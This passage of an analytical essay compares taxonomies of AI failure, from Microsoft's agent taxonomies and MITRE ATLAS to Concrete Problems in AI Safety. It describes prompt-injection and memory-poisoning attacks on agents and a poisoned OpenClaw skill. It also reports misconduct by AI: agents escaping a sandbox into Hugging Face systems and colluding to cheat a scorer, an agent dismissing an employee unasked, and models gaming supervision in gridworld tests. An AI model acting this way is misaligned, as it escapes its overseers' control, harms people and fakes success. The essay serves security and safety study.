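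"Distributional shifts" is more useful. It prompts her to ask how ward images will differ from the training images, a good question that a busy team might never ask. She soon has a long list: other makes of machine, portable machines, patients lying down, children, pacemakers, a flu season in which far more patients are ill. Every item is a distribution shift, but some will ruin the model's accuracy and others will make no difference. The entry gives her no way to tell which, and predicting trouble from all of them would be no better than guessing.

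Suppose the failure comes from the portable machines. In the radiology department, staff used them only for patients too ill to stand, many of whom had pneumonia, so the model learned to associate the look of a portable image with disease. On the wards, nearly every image comes from a portable machine, so the model flags healthy lungs. To foresee this, the designer would have to know two things that aren't in the list: how the hospital decides which machine to use, and that a trained model will pick up any feature that goes along with the label, even one unrelated to lungs.

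The same failure also fits the other three entries. Portable images are often noisier and slightly tilted, which suggests "common corruption". Nobody altered them, so a doctor's collection of the worst cases would be a set of "natural adversarial examples". The team never tried the model on ward images, which is "incomplete testing". Two coders could easily disagree about this failure, and their choice of label affects the repair. An engineer who reads "common corruption" might add noise and tilt to the training images. That wouldn't help, because the failure comes from a false connection the model has learned and not from image quality. Adding portable images of healthy lungs might help, since it could weaken that connection.

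"Incomplete testing" comes closest to an instruction. The designer should run the model on ward images before anyone relies on it, and if she does, she will probably find the fault. The entry doesn't specify how many images she needs, from which wards, or what error rate is too high. It also describes her team's work instead of the model's behaviour, so she can't use it to identify a particular failure in advance. After the fact, it fits almost any failure, because whenever one surprises the developers, someone can say that they should have tested more.

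The lists have no entry for a poor choice of objective, which matters a great deal for this model. In December 2019 a reader commented on the blog Schneier on Security that it belonged on the list. The reader's example was a cancer classifier that minimises the total number of wrong answers, although a false alarm leads to one extra test and a missed cancer may delay treatment by a year. "Reward hacking" is similar, but the paper limits it to reinforcement learning.

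The attack half of the list is more specific about X-rays. Its first example is an attacker who adds noise to a scan so that the model changes its answer from normal to abnormal. A designer learns from the fields that the attacker needs no inside knowledge and breaks no access rule, so a login page won't stop the attack. An ageing detector can also add noise to a scan, and that failure belongs in the other half of the list, which lacks those fields. The remedies overlap, because training the model on noisy images may help with both. But an attacker can search for noise that still works, and search again after each repair. This is a good reason to keep attacks separate from accidents, though it doesn't explain why accidents should have fewer fields.

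### The agent taxonomy of 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, later relied less on the division between intentional and unintentional failures. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* describes how the team recorded its work. By January 2025, it had carried out 80 operations on 100 products. Each record covered the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor could be an attacker or an everyday user, so intent was now covered by one field among several. The records also listed the weakness and the impact separately, which the 2019 list of accidents did not do.

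In April 2025 the team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), which describes 27 failure modes of AI agents and divides them in two ways. Security failures damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, while safety failures usually harm users or society. Novel failures can occur only with agents, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

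| | Novel | Existing |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6, such as slipping a malicious agent into a group of agents | 10, such as poisoning an agent's memory |
| Safety | 4, such as an organisation forgetting how to do work it has handed to agents | 7, such as misinterpreting an instruction |

This taxonomy is a better design tool than the 2019 list because Bryan and colleagues describe the systems where each novel failure is likely, so designers can check their own plans against these descriptions. For example, they consider an agent likely to put its objective ahead of people's safety if the system has a lot of autonomy and can act on its surroundings. The paper also contains mitigations, but matching them to failures takes some work because they are grouped under seven broad headings, such as identity, memory and isolation. Microsoft had promised suggestions for each category of harm when it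 released the taxonomy.

The team also tested one of the failures by building an email assistant that decides for itself what to remember and sending it a message that planted a harmful instruction in its memory. When ten ordinary emails about the company's code arrived later, the assistant forwarded internal information to an outsider in four cases. In the other six, it hadn't checked its memory. The team then told the assistant to check its memory before replying, as a designer might do to make it more helpful, and the attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time. A test of one prototype with ten emails can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an ordinary improvement to an agent can make an attack on it more effective.

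The border between safety and security is less clear than it appears in the table. In one scenario, a manager asks an agent for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. Bryan and colleagues classify this as a security failure, "excessive agency", even though no attacker is involved and the harm falls on a person. In another, an agent deletes every existing record in a database to make room for new ones. Users lose data, which is a loss of availability, but the scenario is listed under safety.

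*Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should refrain from acting, traces the dismissal to an agent's tendency to go ahead when it is unsure. It finds the same cause in a third scenario, which Microsoft lists under safety, where a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole table. If the diagnosis is right, making the agent ask before it takes a drastic step would help with both security and safety failures. A designer who went through the taxonomy category by category could easily miss that. *Designing for Doubt* also cites a 2024 test of 144 cases with no attacker, in which the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time. Those agents are old, but the figure suggests that accidents deserve at least as much attention as attacks.

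### Version 2.0 as a test of version 1.0

In June 2026, Microsoft went back to check its taxonomy of failures in AI agents, after its red team had spent twelve months attacking agents in actual use. Few publishers of failure taxonomies do this. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking, although that version also drew on failures the team had already found in Microsoft's own agents. The paper reports that the tests "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures nobody had anticipated.

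The announcement does not list which predictions fell into which group or identify any that turned out false, but the two documents allow a partial reconstruction. In 2025, Bryan and colleagues called indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A year later, Microsoft reported that it remained the most reliable way for attackers to get in. Memory poisoning, the subject of the email experiment, was also frequent, and the two often occurred together. Testers exploited weaknesses in human approval of agents' actions more consistently than any other failure, and these weaknesses were also listed in 2025.

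All of these count as correct predictions, but Microsoft had classed them all as "existing", meaning that people had already seen them in other AI systems. The novel attacks were bolder predictions and attracted the attention at the time. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a press report from that May, put compromised agents, rogue agents and impersonation first. None of the six novel attacks appears by name among the main findings of the tests. Those predictions could still be correct, since Microsoft may have seen the attacks less often or left them out of a short summary.

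Microsoft's lists are hard to disprove because each entry is only a claim that a failure can happen, and a year without that failure is little evidence against it. Bryan and colleagues did make some testable claims. For example, they expected that a malicious agent posing as a legitimate one would usually do less damage than a compromised agent. Microsoft could have reported whether this turned out to be true.

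The seven categories that Microsoft added are easier to judge.

| New category | What happens | Nearest entry in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A tool or template from outside carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Compromise of a tool or function |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | Agent compromise |
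| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge doesn't check | Agent impersonation |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Harmless-looking content on a screen carries instructions for the agent | Indirect prompt injection |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session biases later steps | Memory poisoning |
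| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker misuses the protocols that connect models to tools | Compromise of a tool or function |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it is built | None |

Microsoft itself links the entries on goal hijacking and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to older entries. MCP has become the usual way to connect models to outside tools. The other pairings follow from the definitions. Microsoft would dispute the pairing for the visual attack, which it says had no meaningful precedent in the first version. But the 2025 definition of indirect prompt injection covered any data source that an agent takes in, which includes a screen.

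Whether the first version missed these failures depends on how narrow the categories are. The team predicted that an attacker could get instructions to an agent through something it reads, which covers the visual attack, but they didn't predict that an attacker could do this through a screen. The hotel chain's categories were too broad in the same way. An engineer about to release an agent that works through a screen needs the narrower description, which Microsoft wrote only after such agents had gone into production.

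Bryan and colleagues seem to have missed capability disclosure in their 2025 taxonomy. They left out weaknesses that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless being an agent made the weakness worse. Capability disclosure is worse in agents, which the team hadn't foreseen. A chatbot that reveals its own instructions mostly embarrasses its owner, but Microsoft found that for an agent, such details often made the most damaging attacks possible.

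The exercise is a weaker test than those of SHERPA and HET. Microsoft describes frequency with phrases such as "very high" instead of numbers, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate. Largely the same team wrote the predictions and looked for the failures. Testers who work from a list tend to find what is on it, so the failures they found that were not on the list are more convincing evidence than those that were. The testers were also professional attackers, which may explain why all seven additions describe what someone could do to an agent or get out of it, and none describes an agent that goes wrong by itself.

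Data from real use offer a partial check on these lists. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* summarises Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which counted attacks on AI systems running on the company's cloud service over 90 days. Malicious links passed through the output of models and tools made up 52 per cent of the attacks, attempts to get around safety rules 16 per cent, abuse of tools and agents 12 per cent, and abuse of identities and credentials 10 per cent. The largest group has no entry of its own in either version of the agent taxonomy. The figures cover only attacks that Microsoft detected and don't show how many succeeded.

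The second version is clearly stronger on remedies. Microsoft tells designers to ask of each category whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. An analyst using SHERPA asks nearly the same questions, but about each step of a task instead of a whole system. Some of the new definitions also suggest a remedy, as the definition of the post-completion error did. In inter-agent trust escalation, the agent in charge accepts what another agent claims about itself, so the designer should make the agent in charge verify those claims. Microsoft recommends cryptographic proof of identity.

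### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a month after version 2.0, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

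OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, says there were about 1,200 agents. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, but coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

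No human attacker directed the agents. Early on, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent, only models "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Greenblatt's summary a month later describes days of coordinated work to make the test's scoring program accept cheats, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a good score.

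Under the 2019 definitions, it is unclear whether the break-in was an intentional or an unintentional failure. An intentional failure needs an active adversary who subverts a system to reach her goals. The definition doesn't mention malice, so the lack of malice here doesn't decide the question. If software can be an adversary, the break-in was an attack with a goal and a victim, but if only a person can be one, it was an accident, and the nearest entries are reward hacking and side effects. There was little reason to settle the point in 2019, because no model could have carried out such a break-in.

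Either classification leaves something out. Someone who files the incident as reward hacking will look at the scoring and the training, but will have nowhere in the 2019 list to record what the agents compromised or which access rules they broke. Filing it as an attack provides those fields, but may lead to better network security without anyone asking why the models behaved as they did. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want) as of security. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes network protections, tighter confinement, and changes to how models are trained and evaluated.

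METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish facts relevant to both of Microsoft's lists. According to The Decoder, these include which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The question about training would have been hard to answer in this case. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, but OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

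Microsoft's agent taxonomy covers this case better. "Insufficient isolation" describes an agent that reaches systems outside its intended scope, and the definition doesn't require an attacker, although the example has one. "Excessive agency" also fits. An engineer who read the 2025 list before the test would have had good reason to check the sandboxes. But OpenAI had isolation controls and the agents got around them, so an engineer who saw the controls in place could have considered the risk addressed. The taxonomy was also written for agents that companies deploy, and a hacking test with reduced safeguards is a harsher setting.

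Neither version of the taxonomy includes agents that work together towards a goal without a human attacker. In the six novel attacks of 2025, an attacker compromises an agent, plants one or interferes with the system that connects them. "Bias amplification", in which a biased agent may pass its bias on to others, needs no attacker, but the entry doesn't describe agents with a shared goal. Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, has since warned that agents will collude with one another "without needing to be compromised", according to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, an October 2026 report in The Indian Express.

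## MITRE ATLAS and the cataloguing of attacks

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. It deliberately leaves out cases with no human attacker, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. Each entry has a rating of the evidence behind it, and MITRE publishes dated releases, so readers can, at least in principle, check whether entries predicted later attacks.

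### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

ATLAS copies the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques. A case study breaks one attack into steps and labels each with a tactic and a technique. A designer can therefore start from an attack on a system like hers, look up its techniques, and find the mitigations MITRE lists for them.

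CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, attributes 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics to ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from sending it queries to holding its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

Staging and model access both appear in a case from 2020, when Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that assigned cloud resources. In the fifth of the eight steps in the ATLAS case study, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the team used the model and its data to prepare misleading inputs offline (staging). They then reached the live model through an exposed interface (model access), checked that the inputs worked (staging again) and used them to make the model decide wrongly (a tactic called "Impact").

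CyberDefenders gives a different account, in which the team copied the model by sending it many queries. A designer who relied on that account would limit queries, while the case study suggests also protecting the stored model and its data.

NIST, the American standards agency, has a simpler taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists its four classes: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. The classes describe what an attack does to the model, so the whole Azure attack counts as evasion. ATLAS divides the same attack into eight steps, and a defender could try to stop it at any of them.

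### A poisoned skill

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works on its user's computer without constant supervision. Users can extend it with "skills", packages written by other people. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw. In one of them, security researchers uploaded a skill with a hidden instruction to a public registry. They exploited a weakness in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

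The table follows this case from technique to mitigation. It matches the events to techniques using MITRE's descriptions of OpenClaw's weaknesses.

| Tactic | Technique | In this case | Mitigations MITRE lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | AI supply chain compromise: AI software | A user installs the poisoned skill | Limits on what the agent's tools may do |
| Execution | Prompt injection | The hidden instruction makes the agent run the researchers' code | Guardrails; no use of tools on untrusted data |
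| Credential Access | Credentials from AI agent configuration | The code could collect passwords the agent has stored | Limits on the permissions of the agent and its tools |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI agent tool | The agent could send the data out | Human approval; guardrails; no use of tools on untrusted data |

The demonstration covered the first two rows, and the other two describe steps MITRE expects an attacker could take next. Each row gives the designer another chance to limit the damage. If she misses the hidden instruction, she may still be able to keep the agent away from the stored passwords.

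The mitigations in MITRE's OpenClaw table are broad categories. The table lists "guardrails", which are filters on what a model reads and writes, for 6 of its 14 techniques. It doesn't specify what the filters should look for or how often attackers get past them. The mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques: malicious links, escape from the agent's closed environment to the host computer, and changes to the agent's configuration.

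The last of these gaps weakens other entries in the table. In another of the four cases, a researcher found that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker take control of OpenClaw and change its configuration so that it no longer asked the user for confirmation. Human approval is one of the mitigations for three other techniques in the table, so an attacker could use a technique that has no mitigation to remove a defence against those three. A designer could miss this because MITRE lists each technique's mitigations separately. GAMA's method for flight decks has a similar weakness because it assesses one error at a time.

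### Growth of the catalogue

ATLAS had 30 techniques in its first release, according to MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021), and the same number in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). By September 2025 it had 66, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Later counts come from companies that work with the data, including ThreatConnect in its *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source |
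|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 | MITRE |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| Version 5.5.0 | 16 | 97 | 58 | Not given | ThreatConnect |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 57 | CyberDefenders |

An export of the May data from MITRE (2026) confirms the count of 101 techniques. The July 2026 data file, also from MITRE (2026), still has 16 tactics and gives 27 May as its last modified date. Some published figures are much higher because they include sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training body, counted 170 "techniques" in August, which matches the May total for techniques and sub-techniques combined.

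ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 35 in the eight months to May 2026. Some of the recent growth comes from a larger group of contributors. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes Secure AI, a project in which MITRE works with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases and began publishing rapid reports on new incidents, starting with OpenClaw.

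Because of this growth, a designer who checked her product against the September 2025 release and launched it the following May would have missed about a third of the techniques then in the catalogue. Some of these may be older attacks that MITRE had only just described.

### Maturity ratings as a test of prediction

Since September 2025, MITRE has published a maturity rating for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users of the website can filter the matrix by this rating, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps them set priorities. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE treats maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood".

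That claim can be tested. In an invented example, MITRE rates 40 techniques as feasible and 40 as demonstrated, and a year later attackers have used 2 of the feasible techniques and 12 of the demonstrated ones. If "demonstrated" counts as a prediction that attackers will use a technique, the hit rate is 12 out of 14 used techniques, or 0.86, and the false alarm rate is 28 out of 66 unused techniques, or 0.42. The sensitivity index is 0.72. If attackers had used 7 of each, the index would be 0.5, and the rating would predict use no better than chance.

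MITRE's release notes don't count the techniques rated feasible that attackers later used, and nobody else appears to have published a count. Counting them requires comparing successive data files, because each file gives a technique's current rating but not the date it changed. The comparison can't go back further than September 2025. A technique that MITRE listed in 2021 received its first rating four years later, by which time attackers may already have used it.

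The ratings also depend on what people document. The sub-technique "Technical Blogs", in which an attacker reads a company's blog posts to learn about its AI, was rated "feasible" in version 5.1.0 of MITRE's data and still had that rating in July 2026. Attackers almost certainly read such blogs, but they rarely leave evidence of it. A technique can therefore stay "feasible" long after attackers start using it, which would make the catalogue's predictions look worse than they are.

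MITRE may have anticipated at least one kind of real attack. In September 2025 it added memory poisoning, the attack that Microsoft tried on its email assistant. MITRE's OpenClaw report of 9 February 2026 rates the technique as demonstrated. A reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* reports that Microsoft confirmed its use in real attacks the same month. If this is right, MITRE listed the technique about five months before anyone confirmed such an attack. But one success is weak evidence of how often MITRE anticipates attacks, and it doesn't show how many other techniques from the September release attackers have ignored.

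### Before or after the event

MITRE has added techniques both before and after the incidents that made them important. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, describes an earlier update in which MITRE and Microsoft added techniques for attacking language models. They based these on incidents that had already happened, such as a leak of private data through a ChatGPT plugin.

The agent techniques of September 2025 are a better example of prediction. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a security company, four months before the first OpenClaw case. Six of them reappear in the OpenClaw table:

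- poisoning an agent's memory or conversation
- changing its configuration
- taking passwords from its configuration
- collecting data from AI services
- sending data out through the agent's tools
- injecting an instruction that waits for a trigger

A designer who read the September release could have asked whether each of these techniques would work on OpenClaw, and the answer would have been yes. But MITRE adds a technique only once there is some evidence for it, so someone had probably already shown that these attacks work on other agents. A designer can use ATLAS to find known attacks that may work on her new product, but it's unlikely to contain an attack that nobody has tried.

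The same designer would also have had many false alarms if she had predicted every technique in the catalogue. At least 52 of the 66 techniques in the September release don't appear in the OpenClaw table. She could have ruled out some of them from how the product works. For example, OpenClaw uses another company's language model, so its designer has little control over attacks on the model's training. By July 2026, MITRE had also labelled techniques by the kind of system they apply to, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI. This should remove some false alarms, although some techniques have all three labels.

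MITRE also says it discovered seven new techniques during the investigation, but it does not mark them in the table. It calls them unique to OpenClaw, yet reports that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. These claims seem to conflict, unless "unique" refers to the particular weaknesses in OpenClaw.

All four cases came from researchers, and none involved a criminal. The researchers found the exposed control panels, published the poisoned skill, discovered the one-click attack and built the malicious web page in the fourth case. Under MITRE's definitions, this kind of work can make a technique "demonstrated" but not "realized". Researchers who know the catalogue may also try the techniques in it first, just as Microsoft's list could have guided its testers.

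Another aim of the investigation was to find techniques that many attacks depend on. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques". The idea is useful for design because a defence at a chokepoint should stop several attacks. According to MITRE's report, the most common techniques are direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. But a common technique is a chokepoint only if the attacker has no substitute for it, and counting how often it appears in four cases can't establish that. MITRE had no mitigation for three techniques, including changes to the configuration.

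### Predicting the next step of an attack

Once an attack has begun, a defender who has seen one technique wants to predict which will follow. ATT&CK is better suited to this than ATLAS because it also records who uses each technique. Version 20 covers 182 groups of attackers, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

The simplest method is to count. If 40 groups in the catalogue have used technique A and 30 of those have also used technique B, then the estimated chance of B, given A, is 75 per cent. This is informative only if B is less common among attackers in general. If 75 per cent of all groups use B, the defender learns nothing about B from seeing A. The counts also reflect what investigators noticed and published, and a list of the techniques a group has used doesn't show their order.

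ATLAS has much less data for such predictions. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025) points out that ATLAS offers case studies instead of a catalogue of groups, software or campaigns. The case studies put the steps in order, but there are only 57 of them. If each had eight steps, as the Azure case does, they would contain about 400 moves from one step to the next. With 101 techniques, there are 10,100 possible moves from one technique to a different one, so most would never appear in the data even if attackers sometimes made them.

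Past behaviour may also become a poorer guide as attackers start to use AI themselves. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at the AI developer Anthropic, used ATT&CK to classify a year of such attacks in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They report that the patterns challenge the traditional assumption that one can judge how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the range of techniques they use.

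Even a good forecast of the next step would mainly help the people who respond to an attack. A designer has to choose defences before there is a first step to observe. She could still use common sequences of steps to decide where to place a second defence in case the first fails.

### Using an attack catalogue in design

*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, sets out a procedure for design teams. The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and marks the components whose failure would be most serious. It then brainstorms techniques an attacker could use against those components, checks which ones existing defences would stop, and applies the mitigations listed for the rest.

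Like SHERPA, this procedure starts from a description of the system, which keeps the team from treating the whole catalogue as a prediction. But an analyst using SHERPA checks every relevant error mode at every step, while here the team brainstorms, so the result probably depends more on who takes part. CyberDefenders suggests a more systematic approach for ATLAS, in which the team goes through the tactics one by one and asks what an attacker could do with the access the system offers. For example, an attacker could try to copy a model that anyone can query, or poison one that learns from what users send it. These pairings are useful because they connect a design choice to the attack it allows.

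Evidence that this improves designs is limited. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends that companies assess ATLAS. It has found that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick. This is practitioners' experience, not a measurement of how many weaknesses teams find with and without the catalogue.

Security teams can also end up treating a catalogue as a checklist. They often describe their "coverage" of ATT&CK, meaning the share of its techniques they have some defence against, which is different from a taxonomy's coverage of observed failures. In *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, MITRE's centre examined 144 rules for detecting attacks in Windows security logs and concluded that matching rules to techniques doesn't show how deep or how good the detection is. Two companies can both mark "prompt injection" as covered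 when one has a filter that blocks a few known phrases and the other has removed the agent's access to anything valuable.

The main argument for an attack catalogue is that attackers reuse methods. Prompt injection worked on chatbots before it worked on OpenClaw, so a designer who knows the method can prepare for it in a product nobody has attacked yet. She can limit what an agent may do with untrusted text without predicting the exact wording of the attack.

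However, attackers also adapt, like the one who searches for new noise after each repair to the X-ray model. This makes a catalogue's predictions harder to score. If designers protect their systems against a listed technique and attackers stop using it, the prediction will count as a false alarm even though the warning was useful.

The other limitation is that MITRE chose to catalogue only what adversaries do. All 16 definitions of tactics in the July 2026 file begin with "The adversary is". The reference page that reported the memory poisoning attacks also compares ATLAS with a list of ten risks for agents from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It lists no match in ATLAS for "cascading failures" and only a partial match for "rogue agents".

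Some of the mitigations also work against accidents. MITRE lists human approval as a mitigation for "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation", and this approval could also stop the agent in Microsoft's scenario from deleting a whole table by mistake. It would help less with the hospital's X-ray model, because a doctor could reject individual wrong answers but the model would keep giving them until someone changed its training.

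## The categories of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

To remove the fault from the X-ray model, its designers have to know which part of their work to redo. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) sorted accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. They wanted problems that researchers could already study by experiment, whereas public discussion of AI accidents had often been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, but the system she built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They supported work on security, privacy and fairness but treated these as separate subjects.

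### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The paper illustrates its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The "objective" in the table is the score that a system is trained to increase.

| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
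| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because it can't ask about every object |
| The objective was right but the learning went wrong | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
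| The objective was right but the learning went wrong | Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The left-hand column is the useful part for a designer because it suggests a check. According to Amodei and colleagues, a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". So if a robot does damage while scoring well, more training won't help and the designer has to change how it is scored. If its score is bad, the scoring already reflects the damage, and she should look at the training instead. Microsoft's 2019 list includes three of the five problems under nearly the same names, but without grouping them, so it doesn't suggest this check.

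The hospital's X-ray model would score badly on ward images by its own measure, which suggests the fault is in the training data. The cancer classifier from Schneier's blog counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, so it can score well and still miss cancers. Its fault is in the objective. "Wrong objective" describes this failure well, while "side effects" and "reward hacking" do not. The three stages therefore cover more failures than the five named problems do.

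Scalable oversight is the hardest of the five categories to distinguish from the others. The cleaning robot's true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses a signal that is easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues point out that such signals make side effects and reward hacking worse. If the robot sweeps the dirt under a rug, one coder could reasonably classify the failure as reward hacking and another as a scalable oversight problem.

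Knowing the category also didn't give a designer in 2016 a finished remedy. For side effects, the paper considers penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then the robot would also resist changes that other people make. Another idea is to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box can cause harm by doing nothing. Penalising the robot's influence fails because, by one standard measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, the same as any other button.

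Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still described the problem as very demanding, because an agent would have to understand the value of everything around it. But it reported some progress with inverse reward design, a method in which the agent treats the reward it has received as incomplete.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind proposed three broader groups. Specification is about whether the objective captures what people want. Robustness is about whether the system stays safe when conditions change or someone interferes. Assurance is about whether people can monitor and control the system while it runs. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* presents the division as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research", a more modest aim than predicting failures.

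Side effects and reward hacking fall under specification, while safe exploration and distribution shift fall under robustness. The main addition is assurance, which determines whether anyone notices a failure and can stop it, and is not itself a kind of failure. For example, Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault by analysing a rise in such events on the road. None of the five problems from 2016 would have prompted a designer to set up that kind of monitoring.

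*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, explains specification by distinguishing what the designer wants, the objective she writes down, and what the system does. A chatbot's designer wants sensible replies, but the objective may be to predict the next word of a text, which CSET calls a powerful though far from perfect substitute.

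The distinction at the middle level is similar to the one between mistakes and slips. A system that pursues the written objective and causes harm resembles a person who carries out a bad plan, although the plan is the designer's. A system that fails to do what the objective rewards is closer to a person who slips. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, adds that such gaps aren't special to machine learning or even to software; machine learning only provides new ways to produce them.

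### Testing the categories in gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, had already turned most of the categories into tests. The tests are small computer games in which an agent moves across a grid one square at a time. The agent receives a visible score, while a hidden score measures what the researchers want. The two scores differ in the specification games but are the same in the robustness games, where any failure must therefore come from the learning. The paper leaves out scalable oversight and problems with several agents. The second omission looks more serious now that OpenAI's agents have worked together to break into Hugging Face.

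Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the games as text and tested four language models on them without explaining the aim. In "Absent Supervisor", an agent that takes a shortcut always loses hidden points, but loses visible points only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 visible points and 13 hidden ones. In "Boat Race", the agent gains points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off again. Its reasoning included a description of this back-and-forth movement, but it carried on. Amodei and colleagues expected this in 2016, writing that an agent with an easy way to get reward "won't be inclined to stop".

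Some of this may be ignorance rather than reward hacking, since nobody had told the models about the laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They call its earlier behaviour a clear exploit, but its visible score wasn't good either, at −20. They reply that a related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, worked out the laps without being told and reached 48. This shows that a model can infer the aim, but not that Qwen3-235B-Instruct had done so.

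Good scores could also be misleading. In a game that tests whether an agent lets people switch it off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it misidentified the off-switch as an item to collect and walked into it.

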